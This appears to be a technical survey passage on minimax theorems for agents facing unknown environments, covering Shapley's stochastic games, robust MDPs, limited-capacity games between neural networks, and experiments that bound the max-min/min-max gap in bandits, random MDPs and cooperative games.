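In the original example, consider the average of "always A" and "always B". In μ1, the agent is still in s at the second step only if it started with A, so to match the averaged frequencies it must play A there with certainty. In μ2, it must play B there with certainty. A memoryless policy cannot do both, even if it knows the step number. A policy with memory can, because its second action can depend on its first.

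A memoryless agent needs p ≈ 0.618 to match the average utility of 2 in μ1, but then it gets only about 1.53 in μ2. The weights w(h, a) in the proof of Kuhn's theorem avoid this conflict because they don't include the transition probabilities, so they are the same in every environment.

### Shapley's stochastic games

Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) studies two players who move together through a set of states. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) describes this as the first general dynamic model of a game. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time, and the two actions determine a payment from one player to the other and the probabilities of the next state. After every step, the game stops with probability at least ζ > 0, so it ends after finitely many steps with probability 1, and expected payoffs are finite (*Stochastic game*,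 *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*). A discount factor of 1 − ζ has the same effect as a constant stopping probability ζ.

With only one state, the payoff of two memoryless strategies is the expected payment per step divided by the probability of stopping. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trace this "ratio game" to von Neumann. The numerator and denominator are both linear in either player's action probabilities, so the ratio is quasi-concave and quasi-convex in them, and Sion's theorem applies.

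A second state can destroy quasi-concavity, even without an opponent. Suppose an agent can either stop with a reward of 1/2 or go on to a second state, where a good action pays 1 and a bad one pays 0. If it goes on with probability g and then plays the good action with probability h, its utility is

gh + (1 − g)/2.

This is 0.5 at (g, h) = (0, 0) and 0.6 at (1, 0.6), but only 0.4 halfway between them. (A small chance of stopping on the way to the second state would change these values only slightly.) Sion's theorem therefore does not apply in general to memoryless strategies in stochastic games.

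Shapley's proof, which Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates in lecture notes, applies a minimax theorem to one state at a time.

1. Guess a value v(x) for every state x. For each pair of actions, add the immediate payment to the expected value of v at the next state, counting 0 if the game stops. This gives a table of payoffs for state x. By von Neumann's theorem the table has a value when both players may randomise. Call it F(v)(x).
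2. If no entry of a table changes by more than δ, its value doesn't change by more than δ either. Two guesses that differ by at most δ give tables that differ by at most (1 − ζ)δ, because the game continues with probability at most 1 − ζ. Applying F thus shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least this factor. Such a map is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point v*.
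3. In every state, let the agent play its optimal lottery in the table built from v*. Whatever the opponent does, the payment now plus v* at the next state is then at least v*(x) on average. Over t steps, this secures v*(x) up to an error of at most 2(1 − ζ)^t M/ζ, where M is the largest possible payment. The error goes to zero as t grows.
4. The same argument limits the agent to v*(x) if the opponent plays its own optimal lotteries. The max-min and min-max values are therefore equal.

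Both players have memoryless optimal strategies, which guarantee the value even against opponents that use the whole history. The proof needs the payoff to be linear only in the lottery over actions at a single state, so it works whatever the payoff's curvature over whole strategies. The solutions at each state combine into optimal strategies for the whole game because both players see the state, and the best way to continue from it does not depend on how they reached it. In an unknown MDP, the agent's best continuation can also depend on its history, which carries evidence about an environment that Nature has already fixed.

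With infinitely many actions, the first step requires a more general minimax theorem. For finitely many states, Sylvain Sorin gives typical conditions on the agent's side: a compact set of actions, a payoff that is upper semicontinuous in the action, and transition probabilities that are continuous in the action.

As ζ approaches zero, the contraction weakens and eventually disappears. Attia and Oliu-Barton report that Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman nevertheless proved in 1982 that these games have a value without discounting, and that it equals the limit of the discounted values.

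### When every stationary point is a best response

Shapley's theorem guarantees that a memoryless saddle point exists, but players who improve their strategies in small steps might never find it. Daskalakis and colleagues studied two players who each run a policy gradient method. After every episode, each player shifts its action probabilities in the direction it estimates will improve its payoff. It bases this estimate on the states, its own actions and its rewards, without seeing the other player's actions.

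Their analysis replaces concavity with gradient dominance, which means that if no small change would noticeably improve a player's payoff, the player must already be close to a best response. Whether this holds depends on where episodes start. In the two-state example above, an agent at (g, h) = (0, 0) gains nothing by raising h, since it never reaches the second state. Raising g lowers its payoff, since it would then reach the second state and play the bad action there. No small change improves on its payoff of 0.5, although (1, 1) gives 1. If half the episodes start in the second state, raising h always helps, and once h exceeds 1/2, raising g helps as well.

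Daskalakis and colleagues measure this with a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often a player's best response visits each state with the probability of starting there. If the coefficient is large, a player's gradient may be close to zero even when the player is far from a best response.

If the players' sets are convex and compact and the payoff has continuous derivatives, gradient dominance on both sides is enough for the equality. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some pair of choices is stationary for both players, meaning that neither can improve to first order. Gradient dominance makes each choice a best response to the other, so the pair is a saddle point. Without gradient dominance, a stationary pair need not be a saddle point. In the earlier game with payoff (x − y)², the pair x = y = 1/2 is stationary for both players, but x = 1/2 is the agent's worst reply to y = 1/2.

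Daskalakis and colleagues have one player learn much more slowly than the other, so that the fast player stays close to a best response. For a target error of ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, the first factor is about 30,000 times smaller. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the mismatch coefficient, 1/ζ and the numbers of states and actions.

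This result covers only the slow player, whose strategies are near-optimal on average over training. A second run with the roles reversed gives a strategy for the other player. With equal step sizes, the two players can cycle even in a game with a single table of payoffs. Averaging their strategies solves the cycling problem for a single table, but the argument relies on convexity, which stochastic games lack. In small experiments, extragradient, in which each player looks one step ahead before moving, converged with equal step sizes. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether it always converges, even in the one-state ratio game.

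### Robust MDPs and rectangular uncertainty

A robust MDP replaces known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build this set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. The policy with the best worst-case performance over the set then performs at least that well in the true environment, with the same confidence.

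The problem becomes much easier if the set is rectangular, which means that Nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed a version in which Nature also chooses separately for each action. Let γ be the discount factor and let 𝒫(x, a) be the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state x. The worst-case value V then satisfies

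V(x) = max_a [ r(x, a) + γ min_{p in 𝒫(x, a)} Σ p(x′) V(x′) ].

In the weaker form, called s-rectangular, Nature chooses the distributions for all actions in a state together, and does not see the agent's action first. If φ is the agent's lottery over actions and 𝒫(x) is the set from which Nature chooses, the recursion becomes

V(x) = max_φ min_{P in 𝒫(x)} Σ_a φ(a) [ r(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | a) V(x′) ].

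Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, call the two opponents "current-action-aware" and "current-action-unaware". They suggest the first for an investor whose trades may provoke a market reaction. The second suits a workshop choosing how fast to serve a customer, because that choice does not affect when the next customer arrives. An opponent that sees the action would make the workshop plan too cautiously.

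The maximum and the minimum can be exchanged without convexity or randomisation if Nature chooses separately for each action, because it can choose the worst distribution for every action in advance and gains nothing from seeing the action. In the s-rectangular version, one choice may have to be bad for several actions at once. The expression is linear in φ and in P, and the lotteries φ form a compact convex set, so Kneser's theorem allows the exchange if 𝒫(x) is convex. If 𝒫(x) is also compact, Nature attains its minimum.

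The rest follows Shapley's proof. Discounting makes the recursion a contraction, and rectangularity lets Nature combine its choices in the separate states into one MDP. No policy can earn more than V in this MDP, and the agent's memoryless policy guarantees V even if Nature changes the transition probabilities during the run. Nature therefore gains nothing by using a prior instead of this MDP. *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Le Tallec, 2007) treats the problem as a zero-sum game between a controller and Nature. With a fixed horizon, Nature's worst choice can differ from step to step, so the argument also requires that Nature can choose separately at each step.

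### Why the rectangular example has value 1.75

In the rectangular version of the two-environment example, Nature mixes the two transition rules whenever the agent is in s. Action A keeps the agent there with probability θ and action B with probability 1 − θ. Nature may choose a new θ at each step. If the agent plays A with probability q, it stays in s with probability qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ). Either player can make this probability 1/2, the agent by choosing q = 1/2 or Nature by choosing θ = 1/2.

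With one step left, being in s is worth 1. With two steps left it is worth 1 + ½·1 = 1.5, and with three, 1 + ½·1.5 = 1.75. Both orders of moves give 1.75, and the agent can achieve it by tossing a new coin at each step. Memory would not help the agent, because at θ = 1/2 every action keeps it in s with probability 1/2, whatever has happened before.

A prior that gives μ1 and μ2 probability 1/2 each also makes A safe with probability 1/2 at the first step, but if A works once, it will certainly work again. The agent can learn from the first step because the prior mixes complete environments. In the rectangular game, Nature mixes the rule used at each step, so the agent learns nothing from the first step. A history-dependent agent can guarantee 2 under the prior but only 1.75 in the rectangular game.

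| What Nature may choose | The agent's policies | Max-min value | Min-max value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prior over μ1 and μ2 | Using the history | 2 | 2 |
| A prior over μ1 and μ2 | Memoryless | 1.75 | 2 |
| A mixture of the two rules at each step | Memoryless or using the history | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Any transition for each action separately | Memoryless or using the history | 1 | 1 |

Rectangularity closes the gap for the memoryless agent by strengthening Nature, which lowers the min-max value. Memory closed it by raising the value that the agent can guarantee. In the last row, Nature can make both actions lead to the absorbing state, so the agent receives only the first step's reward.

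Convexity matters here too. If Nature had to announce θ as either 0 or 1 for each step, the agent would always know the safe action and collect 3 when Nature moves first. When the agent moves first, it could still guarantee only 1.75.

Rectangularity can make the agent far too pessimistic if the environment is really fixed. Over ten steps, the rectangular value is about 1.998, while an agent facing a prior over μ1 and μ2 can guarantee 5.5. Le Tallec reduces this pessimism by penalising Nature for choosing unlikely transition probabilities. Suppose A is probably the safe action, and the penalty adds 0.2(1 − θ) to the agent's reward each time Nature chooses θ. The value then rises from 1.75 to 1.9, including the added reward. Nature still chooses θ = 1/2, but the agent now plays A with probability 0.5625 at the first step and 0.6 at the second. The penalty is linear in θ, so the order of moves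 still doesn't matter.

### Sets that are not rectangular

Uncertainty about different states often has a common cause. A set of MDPs that reflects this may be convex and compact without being rectangular, and the equality can then fail if Nature has to choose a single MDP.

Suppose the agent chooses between two routes to a goal with a reward of 1. Each route has two gates, and passing either one is enough to reach the goal. Each gate on the first route opens with probability θ, and each gate on the second with probability 1 − θ, independently of the others. The agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − (1 − θ)² on the first route and 1 − θ² on the second.

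If Nature commits first, its best choice is θ = 1/2, and the agent gets 3/4. If the agent commits first, it can do no better than toss a coin between the routes. Nature then chooses θ = 0 or θ = 1, so one route is certain to fail and the agent gets 1/2. The set of MDPs is convex, because every transition probability is linear in θ, but success depends on products of those probabilities. The utility of the coin toss is highest at θ = 1/2, so it is not quasi-convex in θ.

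Nature could restore the equality with a prior that gives θ = 0 and θ = 1 equal probability, which limits the agent to 1/2. The equality would also hold if Nature could choose the probability for every gate separately. The problem would then be rectangular, and Nature could keep all four gates shut, making both values 0.

Computation also becomes harder without rectangularity. Le Tallec proves that finding the best worst case is then NP-hard even if the uncertain parameters have only two possible values.

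Full rectangularity is not always necessary, though. Suppose every next-state distribution is a known weighted average of a few unknown distributions w₁, …, w_k, which Nature chooses separately from one another:

P(x′ | x, a) = Σ_i u_i(x, a) w_i(x′).

The weights u_i(x, a) are non-negative and sum to 1. The w_i could describe how a patient's condition develops under a few underlying health factors. Nature's choice of w₁ affects all the states at once, so the set is not rectangular. But for any values V(x′) of the next states, the worst w_i is the one with the lowest average Σ w_i(x′)V(x′), which does not depend on the current state or action. If Nature can attain these minima, a single permitted MDP is therefore worst in all states simultaneously. This is the important condition, and under it the recursion and the equality hold as in the rectangular case.

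### Games between neural networks

A payoff is rarely concave or convex in a neural network's parameters. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) look instead at the functions or probability distributions that the networks represent, which they call models. They assume that the payoff is concave in one player's model and convex in the other's.

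One example is the Wasserstein GAN, in which a generator produces artificial images and a discriminator assigns each image a score. The discriminator is trained to make the average score of real images exceed that of artificial ones by as much as possible. This difference is linear in the scoring function and in the distribution of artificial images, however complicated the networks are. Mixing two generators means drawing each image at random from one or the other, and mixing two discriminators means averaging their scores. Averaging the weights of two networks generally doesn't produce either kind of mixture.

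The models that a fixed-size network can represent need not form a convex set, so Sion's theorem does not apply directly. Gidel and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

1. They let each player choose any average or mixture of its models. If the original sets of models are compact, Sion's theorem gives exact equality over these enlarged sets.
2. They show that mixtures of finitely many models come within ε of the value if the payoff is bilinear in the models and changes at a limited rate with the parameters. For networks with ten parameters, payoffs that vary by at most 1, and ε = 0.1, their bound allows about 25,600 models if the remaining constants equal 1.
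3. They combine the models into one larger network. A wider network can reproduce an average of functions exactly. For mixtures of distributions, their construction uses networks with the common ReLU activation function and a single random input, and it has a small error that shrinks as the permitted weights grow.

The resulting theorem proves only approximate equality, and only against smaller opponents. It provides a network for each player that does almost as well as the player could by moving second, when the opposing network has fewer parameters. The shortfall is at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the bound on the weights grows. Opponents of the same size may still be able to exploit either network by more than this.

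The opponent may have to be much smaller than the player, because the number of parameters it is allowed grows roughly as ε times the square root of the player's number. If we ignore a constant and a logarithmic factor, a network with a million parameters and ε = 0.01 would have a guarantee only against opponents with about ten. Gidel and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no guarantee when ε times this square root is below 1. They think other activation functions would also work, but leave open the extension to several random inputs.

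They apply the same idea to reinforcement learning with policies that receive a random input z. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, has such a policy, where z describes how to begin the game and comes from data on human players. If z stays fixed during a run, it can serve as the random number that lets one network follow a lottery over plans.

A memoryless network can close most of its gap in the two-environment example this way. Let z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the network play A in state s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−k(1/2 − z))) at every step. For large k, it nearly always plays A when z is below 1/2 and B when z is above 1/2. Its utility in both environments is

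2 − tanh(k/4)/k.

This approaches 1.75 as k goes to zero, when the network ignores z. It is about 1.90 for k = 10 and 1.99 for k = 100, so a bound on the network's weights keeps the guarantee slightly below 2.

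## Experiments in which the equality appears to hold

When no theorem covers a problem, an experiment can still limit the size of the gap. Any policy π and any prior β, however poorly chosen, enclose the max-min and min-max values between two numbers:

min_μ U(π, μ) ≤ max-min value ≤ min-max value ≤ U*(β).

The first inequality holds because the agent could have chosen π, and the last because Nature could have chosen β. The gap is therefore at most U*(β) − min_μ U(π, μ). For regret, the bound is the largest regret of π in any environment minus the lowest Bayesian regret any policy achieves against β.

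In the two-environment example, the policy q = 0.4 has utilities 1.8 and 2.2, and U* is 2 at the even prior. This policy and prior show that the gap is at most 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. With q = 1/2 the bound falls to zero, which proves the equality without a minimax theorem. A positive bound does not prove that there is a gap, since a better policy or a worse prior might still reduce it.

The bound is the sum of two quantities that are never negative:

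[U*(β) − U(π, β)] + [U(π, β) − min_μ U(π, μ)].

The first is how much the agent could still gain by responding better to β, and the second is how much Nature could still gain by responding better to π. Both are zero exactly when π and β form a saddle point.

### How a learned score can hide a gap

Nobody can compute U*(β) in a large problem, and an experiment might use the score of a policy trained against β instead. That score is at most U*(β), so the calculated difference can be smaller than the true bound, and may even be smaller than the gap itself.

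The memoryless agent in the two-environment example, whose true gap is 0.25, shows how this happens. Suppose training starts with an even prior and both actions equally likely, as in a softmax policy with all weights at zero. The agent's utility under that prior is p² − p + 2, which has zero slope at p = 1/2, so exact gradient steps do not change the policy. Nature does not change the prior either, because both environments give utility 1.75. The trained policy therefore scores 1.75 both against the prior and in its worst environment, and the calculated difference is zero. But p = 1/2 is the lowest point of the agent's utility curve, and "always A" would score 2 against the same prior.

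Testing too few environments can also make the difference look too small, because the lowest utility among those tried may be higher than the lowest overall but never lower. Regret estimates have a third source of error. If the oracle is a trained policy, it may score too low and make every regret look smaller than it is.

A safe substitute for U*(β) must be at least as large as U*(β). The average utility of an oracle that knows the environment, Σ β(μ) U*(μ), meets this condition and is easier to compute because each term concerns a single known MDP. In the example it is 3, and the bound for q = 0.4 rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The new bound is valid but loose, since the agent does not have the oracle's knowledge.

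### Multiplicative weights

The algorithm that Androulakis and Dimitrakakis adapted from online learning produces both sides of the bound by itself. It needs a finite list of N policies, with utilities scaled to lie between −1 and 1. All weights start at 1. In round k the agent plays each policy with probability proportional to its weight, Nature replies with the prior β_k that is worst for this lottery, and the agent updates the weight of every policy π_i:

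w_i ← w_i (1 + ℓ U(π_i, β_k)), with ℓ = √(log N / K).

Here K is the planned number of rounds, which must be large enough that ℓ ≤ 1/2. Over all K rounds, the agent's total score is at most 2√(K log N) below the best single policy's total, so the average shortfall per round is at most 2√(log N / K).

A short argument turns this into a bound on the gap for lotteries over the N policies.

1. Average the agent's lotteries over the rounds, and average Nature's priors in the same way.
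2. Nature chose the worst prior in every round, so the agent's average score is at most what the average lottery guarantees.
3. The best single policy's average score is the highest utility that any of the N policies reaches against the average prior.
4. The difference between these two numbers, which bounds the gap, is therefore at most 2√(log N / K).

Since K can be arbitrarily large, the gap is zero. The algorithm thus gives another proof of von Neumann's theorem when Nature also has finitely many environments.

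In the two-environment example, subtracting 2 puts the utilities of "always A" and "always B" on the required scale, and 278 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. If Nature breaks the first tie by choosing μ1, the agent raises the weight of "always A", Nature then chooses μ2, and the weights become equal again. The average prior gives each environment probability 1/2, and the average q is 1/2 + ℓ/4, or about 0.5125. That policy guarantees 1.975, so the actual gap is at most 0.025.

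The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N. For the two million deterministic policies of the three-step example, about 5,800 rounds guarantee a bound of 0.1. With five steps, the formula gives about 94,500 rounds, but each round would update about 4 × 10¹⁰² weights.

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis also consider estimating the utilities from simulated runs, which adds the sampling errors to the bound. Androulakis controls these errors with Hoeffding's inequality. For utilities between 0 and 1, it requires about 18,400 runs to estimate one policy's utility in one environment to within 0.01 with 95 per cent probability. He also describes a simpler method, which estimates every policy's utility in every environment, finds the worst prior for these estimates and returns a best response to it. He notes that this wastes time on policies that are never useful. The method can also return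 "always A" in the two-environment example, where that policy guarantees only 1.

### Cutting planes

The cutting-plane method of Buening and colleagues searches directly over priors. For each prior it tries, the regret of the best response is a lower bound on minimax regret. Solving the small game in which the agent's only pure strategies are the best responses found so far gives an upper bound.

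In the two-environment example, a first trial at β = 0.8 gives a lower limit of 0.4 and, as shown earlier, rules out every prior above 0.8. The second trial is at β = 0.4, the midpoint of the remaining range, where "always B" has a regret of 0.8, which becomes the new lower limit. Mixing the two policies evenly gives a regret of 1 in each environment, so the gap after two trials is at most 0.2. The next trials are at 0.6 and 0.5. At 0.5 the lower limit reaches 1, which closes the gap.

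With high probability, at most (2/3)^T of the original volume of priors remains after T cuts. The guarantee is probabilistic because the method estimates the centre of the remaining set by random sampling. A small volume limits the error in the value, although the remaining priors may still lie far apart. Let v be the largest regret that Nature can force, and let β* be the prior with which Nature forces it.

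1. Shrink the whole set of priors towards β* until it is δ times as wide. With n environments, the shrunken copy has δ^(n−1) of the original volume.
2. The lowest achievable regret is concave in the prior and never negative, so at every prior in the copy it is at least (1 − δ)v.
3. Once the remaining volume is smaller than that of the copy, the method must have discarded some prior in the copy.
4. The trial prior that led to this discard forces at least as much regret as the discarded prior, and therefore at least (1 − δ)v.

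For δ = 0.1, this takes 6 cuts with two environments and 86 with sixteen, so the number of environments is a minor obstacle. A larger one is computing an exact Bayes-optimal policy for each cut, which is practical only for short horizons. If the policies are only within ε of optimal, their regret may overstate the lower limit by up to ε, so one has to subtract ε before using it.

### Gradient descent-ascent

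Gradient descent-ascent can handle neural networks and long runs, but its guarantees are weaker. For a finite set of MDPs, the derivative of the Bayesian regret with respect to an environment's probability is the policy's regret in that environment. Gradient ascent on the prior therefore shifts probability towards the environments where the policy's regret is highest.

In the two-environment example, let the agent adjust q directly. The Bayesian regret is

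L(q, β) = 1 − 4(q − 1/2)(β − 1/2).

If both players take simultaneous steps of size η, they circle the saddle point at (1/2, 1/2), and each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + 16η²). With η = 0.01, a distance of 0.1 grows to 0.5 in about 2,000 steps, by which time q swings across almost its whole range. The average of q over a full turn stays close to 1/2, but the algorithm returns a single policy and prior drawn at random from the run.

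Buening and colleagues use a convergence theorem by Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) to guarantee an approximately stationary point for finitely many MDPs and softmax policies. Such a point need not be close to a saddle point, and the bound on the number of steps needed to reach one is far too large to be practical, because it includes a factor of T¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ for a run of 1,000 steps.

For Dirichlet priors and parametric policies, they state that no guarantee exists. Nature then adjusts the parameters α of the prior by sampling MDPs and moving the parameters so that MDPs with high regret become more likely. If μ_i is the probability of moving to state i after some action, the logarithm of the prior's density changes with α_i at the rate

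ψ(Σ_j α_j) − ψ(α_i) + ln μ_i,

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Starting from a uniform prior over two next states, this rate is 1 + ln μ_i. A sampled MDP with high regret therefore pushes α_i up if μ_i is above about 0.37, and down otherwise. These steps need only simulated runs, so they remain feasible when nobody can compute a best response. But they provide neither an exact U*(β) nor the policy's regret in its worst environment.

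### Bandits with Beta priors

In their first experiment, Buening and colleagues searched for the worst prior in Bernoulli bandits, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Rewards are discounted and the horizon is infinite. For independent arms, it is Bayes-optimal to always pull the arm with the highest Gittins index, a number computed for each arm from its own prior and results. Nature therefore chose among products of Beta distributions, one for each arm.

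When one arm's prior was fixed and the other's varied, the lowest achievable regret was high if the two priors had about the same mean, and it seemed to peak when they were identical. It also tended to rise as the Beta parameters fell, which makes the prior less informative. When both priors could vary and the discount factor was 0.9, the worst choice for each arm was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8), whose density is slightly higher near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The worst parameters increased with the number of arms and with the discount factor.

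Very small parameters make learning too easy to be the worst case here. In the limit, each arm gives a reward either always or never, and one pull reveals which. The agent loses a single reward when the first arm it tries is bad and the other is good, which happens a quarter of the time.

The experiment computes only Nature's side of the bound, a prior that forces a certain regret. It does not provide a policy whose regret stays near that level for every pair of arms. No such policy can exist if the worst Beta product has finite, positive parameters, as the search suggests.

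1. Suppose the game over Beta products had a value v. A minimax policy would then have regret at most v for every pair of arms, because Beta products can concentrate around any pair.
2. Its average regret under the worst product would be exactly v, since no policy does better than v against that prior.
3. The worst product has positive density throughout the square of possible pairs, and regret varies continuously with the arms' probabilities. The regret would therefore have to equal v for every pair.
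4. If both arms pay with the same probability, every policy has zero regret. But v is positive, which is a contradiction.

The search result is therefore evidence of a gap for this family. The gap arises for the same reason as it did earlier for independent priors, because Nature cannot avoid pairs in which the agent's choice hardly matters. If Nature could also use correlated priors, the gap would disappear, but the Gittins index would no longer give the best response.

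### Small random sets of MDPs

In the second experiment, Buening and colleagues generated finite sets of MDPs with random transition probabilities. The agent starts in the first state and earns a reward of 1 whenever it takes the first action in the last state. Each run has only five steps, which makes it possible to compute exact best responses.

In their plot for two MDPs, described earlier, the flat line of the mixed policy touches the regret curve at its peak, so the upper and lower limits coincide and the gap is zero. Their theorem for finite sets already guarantees this result, so the plot is more a check on the computation than new evidence about the equality.

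The same plot includes posterior sampling, the once-per-episode form of Thompson sampling, with the sampling probabilities matched to the prior. Its regret curve is quadratic. In the two-environment example, the agent draws μ1 with probability β and then plays A, so it guesses wrongly with probability 2β(1 − β) and its regret is 4β(1 − β). At β = 1/2 it plays A or B with equal probability, which is the minimax policy. Posterior sampling matches the minimax policy here because the example is symmetric. When "always A" had utilities (5, 1) and "always B" had (2, 3), the worst prior gave the first environment probability 0.4, so posterior sampling would play "always A" with probability 0.4 instead of the minimax-regret policy's 0.6.

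For larger problems, they generated five sets of 16 MDPs, this time with a discount factor of 0.9. For each set they compared the worst-case regret of the minimax policy with that of the best response to a uniform prior, and they report that the minimax policy did significantly better. It could not have done worse, because it minimises worst-case regret. The comparison measures how much an agent can lose by assuming that all environments are equally likely. Both numbers are upper limits on minimax regret, so they do not bound the gap. Bounding it also requires a lower limit, which the lowest achievable regret at the worst prior would provide.

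Jorge plots a related comparison for mixtures of the uniform prior and the worst-case prior. The minimax policy had lower regret than the best response to the uniform prior, except at the mixtures closest to uniform. Part of this result is inevitable. A fixed policy's regret is linear in the mixing weight, so the two policies' regrets can cross at most once, unless they are equal throughout. The best response to the uniform prior cannot have the higher regret under that prior, and an exact minimax policy cannot have the higher regret under the worst-case prior. The comparison can show where the regrets cross, and a crossing near the uniform prior means that the minimax policy's regret is only slightly higher there.

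### Dirichlet priors and runs of 1,000 steps

The third experiment goes beyond the theorem for finite sets. Buening and colleagues used MDPs with five states and two actions, a horizon of 1,000 steps and Dirichlet-product priors. They trained a history-dependent softmax policy and the prior together by gradient descent-ascent. They describe the setting as one "where a value may not exist".

They compared the resulting minimax policy with policies trained as best responses to the uniform prior and to the worst prior they had found. They tested the policies on six priors: the uniform prior, the worst prior, two intermediate ones, a roughly uniform distribution over deterministic MDPs, and a prior concentrated on the standard test problem Chain. The minimax policy was the most robust overall. They add that the solution is only approximate and may not be robust to every change of prior.

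These results do not bound the gap. The highest regret over six priors may be well below the highest regret over all environments. With five states and two actions, for instance, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, deterministic MDPs, and a total failure in one of them would barely change the average. The plot also gives the 99.9th percentile, but the remaining 0.1 per cent still includes almost 10,000 of these MDPs. On Nature's side, the best responses are trained policies, whose regret may be higher than the lowest achievable. Both errors make the two sides look closer than they are.

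The bandit argument also applies here if rewards depend only on the state. In some MDPs, both actions are then equivalent in every state, so every policy has zero regret, but a Dirichlet product with finite parameters still has positive density around those MDPs. If such a product is the worst prior in the family and forces positive regret, the game has a gap. A policy can still be more robust than others in a game with a gap, because robustness depends only on what the agent achieves when it commits first.

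Jorge draws similarly limited conclusions in the discussion chapter of his thesis. He writes that some of the results indicate that worst-case priors help with robustness. He calls theoretical results for parametric families, such as Dirichlet priors, an interesting direction for future work, since the existing results for these families are only experimental.

### Environments chosen during training

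Villin and colleagues describe several methods in which other researchers adapt the set of environments while the agent learns. The methods differ in what the adversary or the sampling rule tries to maximise. Dennis and colleagues (2020) use regret to choose among generated environments, which avoids unsolvable or uninformative ones. Pinto and colleagues (2017) let an adversary disturb the environment to lower the agent's utility. Jiang and colleagues (2021) favour environments in which the agent's predictions have large errors, and found that this improved learning speed and performance in new environments.

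Only the first two correspond to the regret and utility games. The agent and Nature do not compete over prediction error, so better results from using it are not direct evidence about the equality. Bounding the gap for the regret-based method would require the largest regret over every environment the generator can produce, not just those it did produce. It would also require the lowest achievable Bayesian regret for some distribution of generated environments, and good performance in new environments does not establish either number.

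### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Villin and colleagues tested worst-case training on teams, where the unknown environment is the choice of partners. Their first test is a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent trains with nine fixed partners and with a copy of itself. All computations are exact.

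The paper's published scores bound the gap between the max-min and min-max values in the utility game. The policy trained for worst-case utility earned at least 3.00 in every training scenario. If Nature chooses the partner that always defects, no policy can earn more than 3 points, one per round. Both values are therefore 3, up to rounding. The equality holds because "always defect" earns at least one point per round with any partner, including a copy. The paper's corollary does not establish this result, because its proof fails when two copies randomise independently.

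The policy at this saddle point cooperates poorly. Its regret in its worst scenario was 9.00, which is what each of two copies loses by defecting and earning 3 instead of cooperating and earning 12. Villin and colleagues observe that Nature concentrated on the defecting partner during training, so the agent never learned to respond to a cooperative one. Training for worst-case regret reduced the largest regret to 3.79, compared with 4.97 for a best response to the uniform prior. Villin and colleagues do not report the lowest Bayesian regret at a worst-case prior, so these figures give only the upper bound for the regret game.

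They then tested the policies with 512 new partners, each close to one of the training partners. The lowest utilities were 3.00 for the utility-trained policy, 2.78 for the regret-trained one and 2.48 for the uniform best response. Their theory limits the drop in worst-case utility to εT²r/2, where ε is the distance to the nearest training partner and r is the largest reward in a step. With ε = 0.5, T = 3 and r = 5, this limit is 11.25 on a scale from 0 to 15. The policies were therefore much more robust than the theory guarantees, but this result covers only the partners they sampled.

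The second test uses a cooking game from Melting Pot, a collection of problems for several agents. Two cooks with a limited view of their kitchen must prepare and deliver soup together, and each delivery earns 20 points. The policies are recurrent neural networks, trained with ten partners in each of two kitchens and tested with ten new partners. The table gives average results over both kitchens and three training runs.

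| How the policy was trained | Lowest utility, training partners | Largest regret, training partners | Lowest utility, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case utility | 225.3 | 266.0 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 144.3 | 230.7 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform prior over partners | 96.8 | 357.6 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Past versions of itself | 0.2 | 483.5 | 16.7 | 369.7 |
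| Copies of itself | 15.7 | 460.8 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

With the training partners, each worst-case method did best by its own criterion. With the new partners, the difference between the two methods' lowest utilities was well within the statistical error, but both did better than the other three methods. On Melting Pot's own test scenarios, the utility-trained policy had the highest worst-case utility, 224.9, and the smallest worst-case regret, 118.0.

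A learned best response can be unreliable. The policy trained on the uniform prior averaged 209.7 with its training partners, but the utility-trained policy averaged 266.9 on the same prior, so the supposed best response was at least 57 points short of optimal. If 209.7 were U* at the uniform prior, subtracting the guarantee of 225.3 would give a bound of −15.6, which is impossible because the gap can never be negative. Using 266.9 instead gives 41.6, but this is not a valid bound either, because a better policy may exist.

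Villin and colleagues suggest that the worst-case distributions acted as a curriculum, helping the agent explore and learn faster than it did with a fixed uniform distribution. Such an advantage comes from training and would not require the game to have a value. They also suspect that poor estimates of what is achievable with each partner made their regret figures less accurate. The estimates came from training a separate policy for ten million steps per scenario, a quarter of the training given to the main policies. If an estimate is too low, the true regret is larger than reported, and Nature may have overlooked the partners with whom the agent had most to gain.
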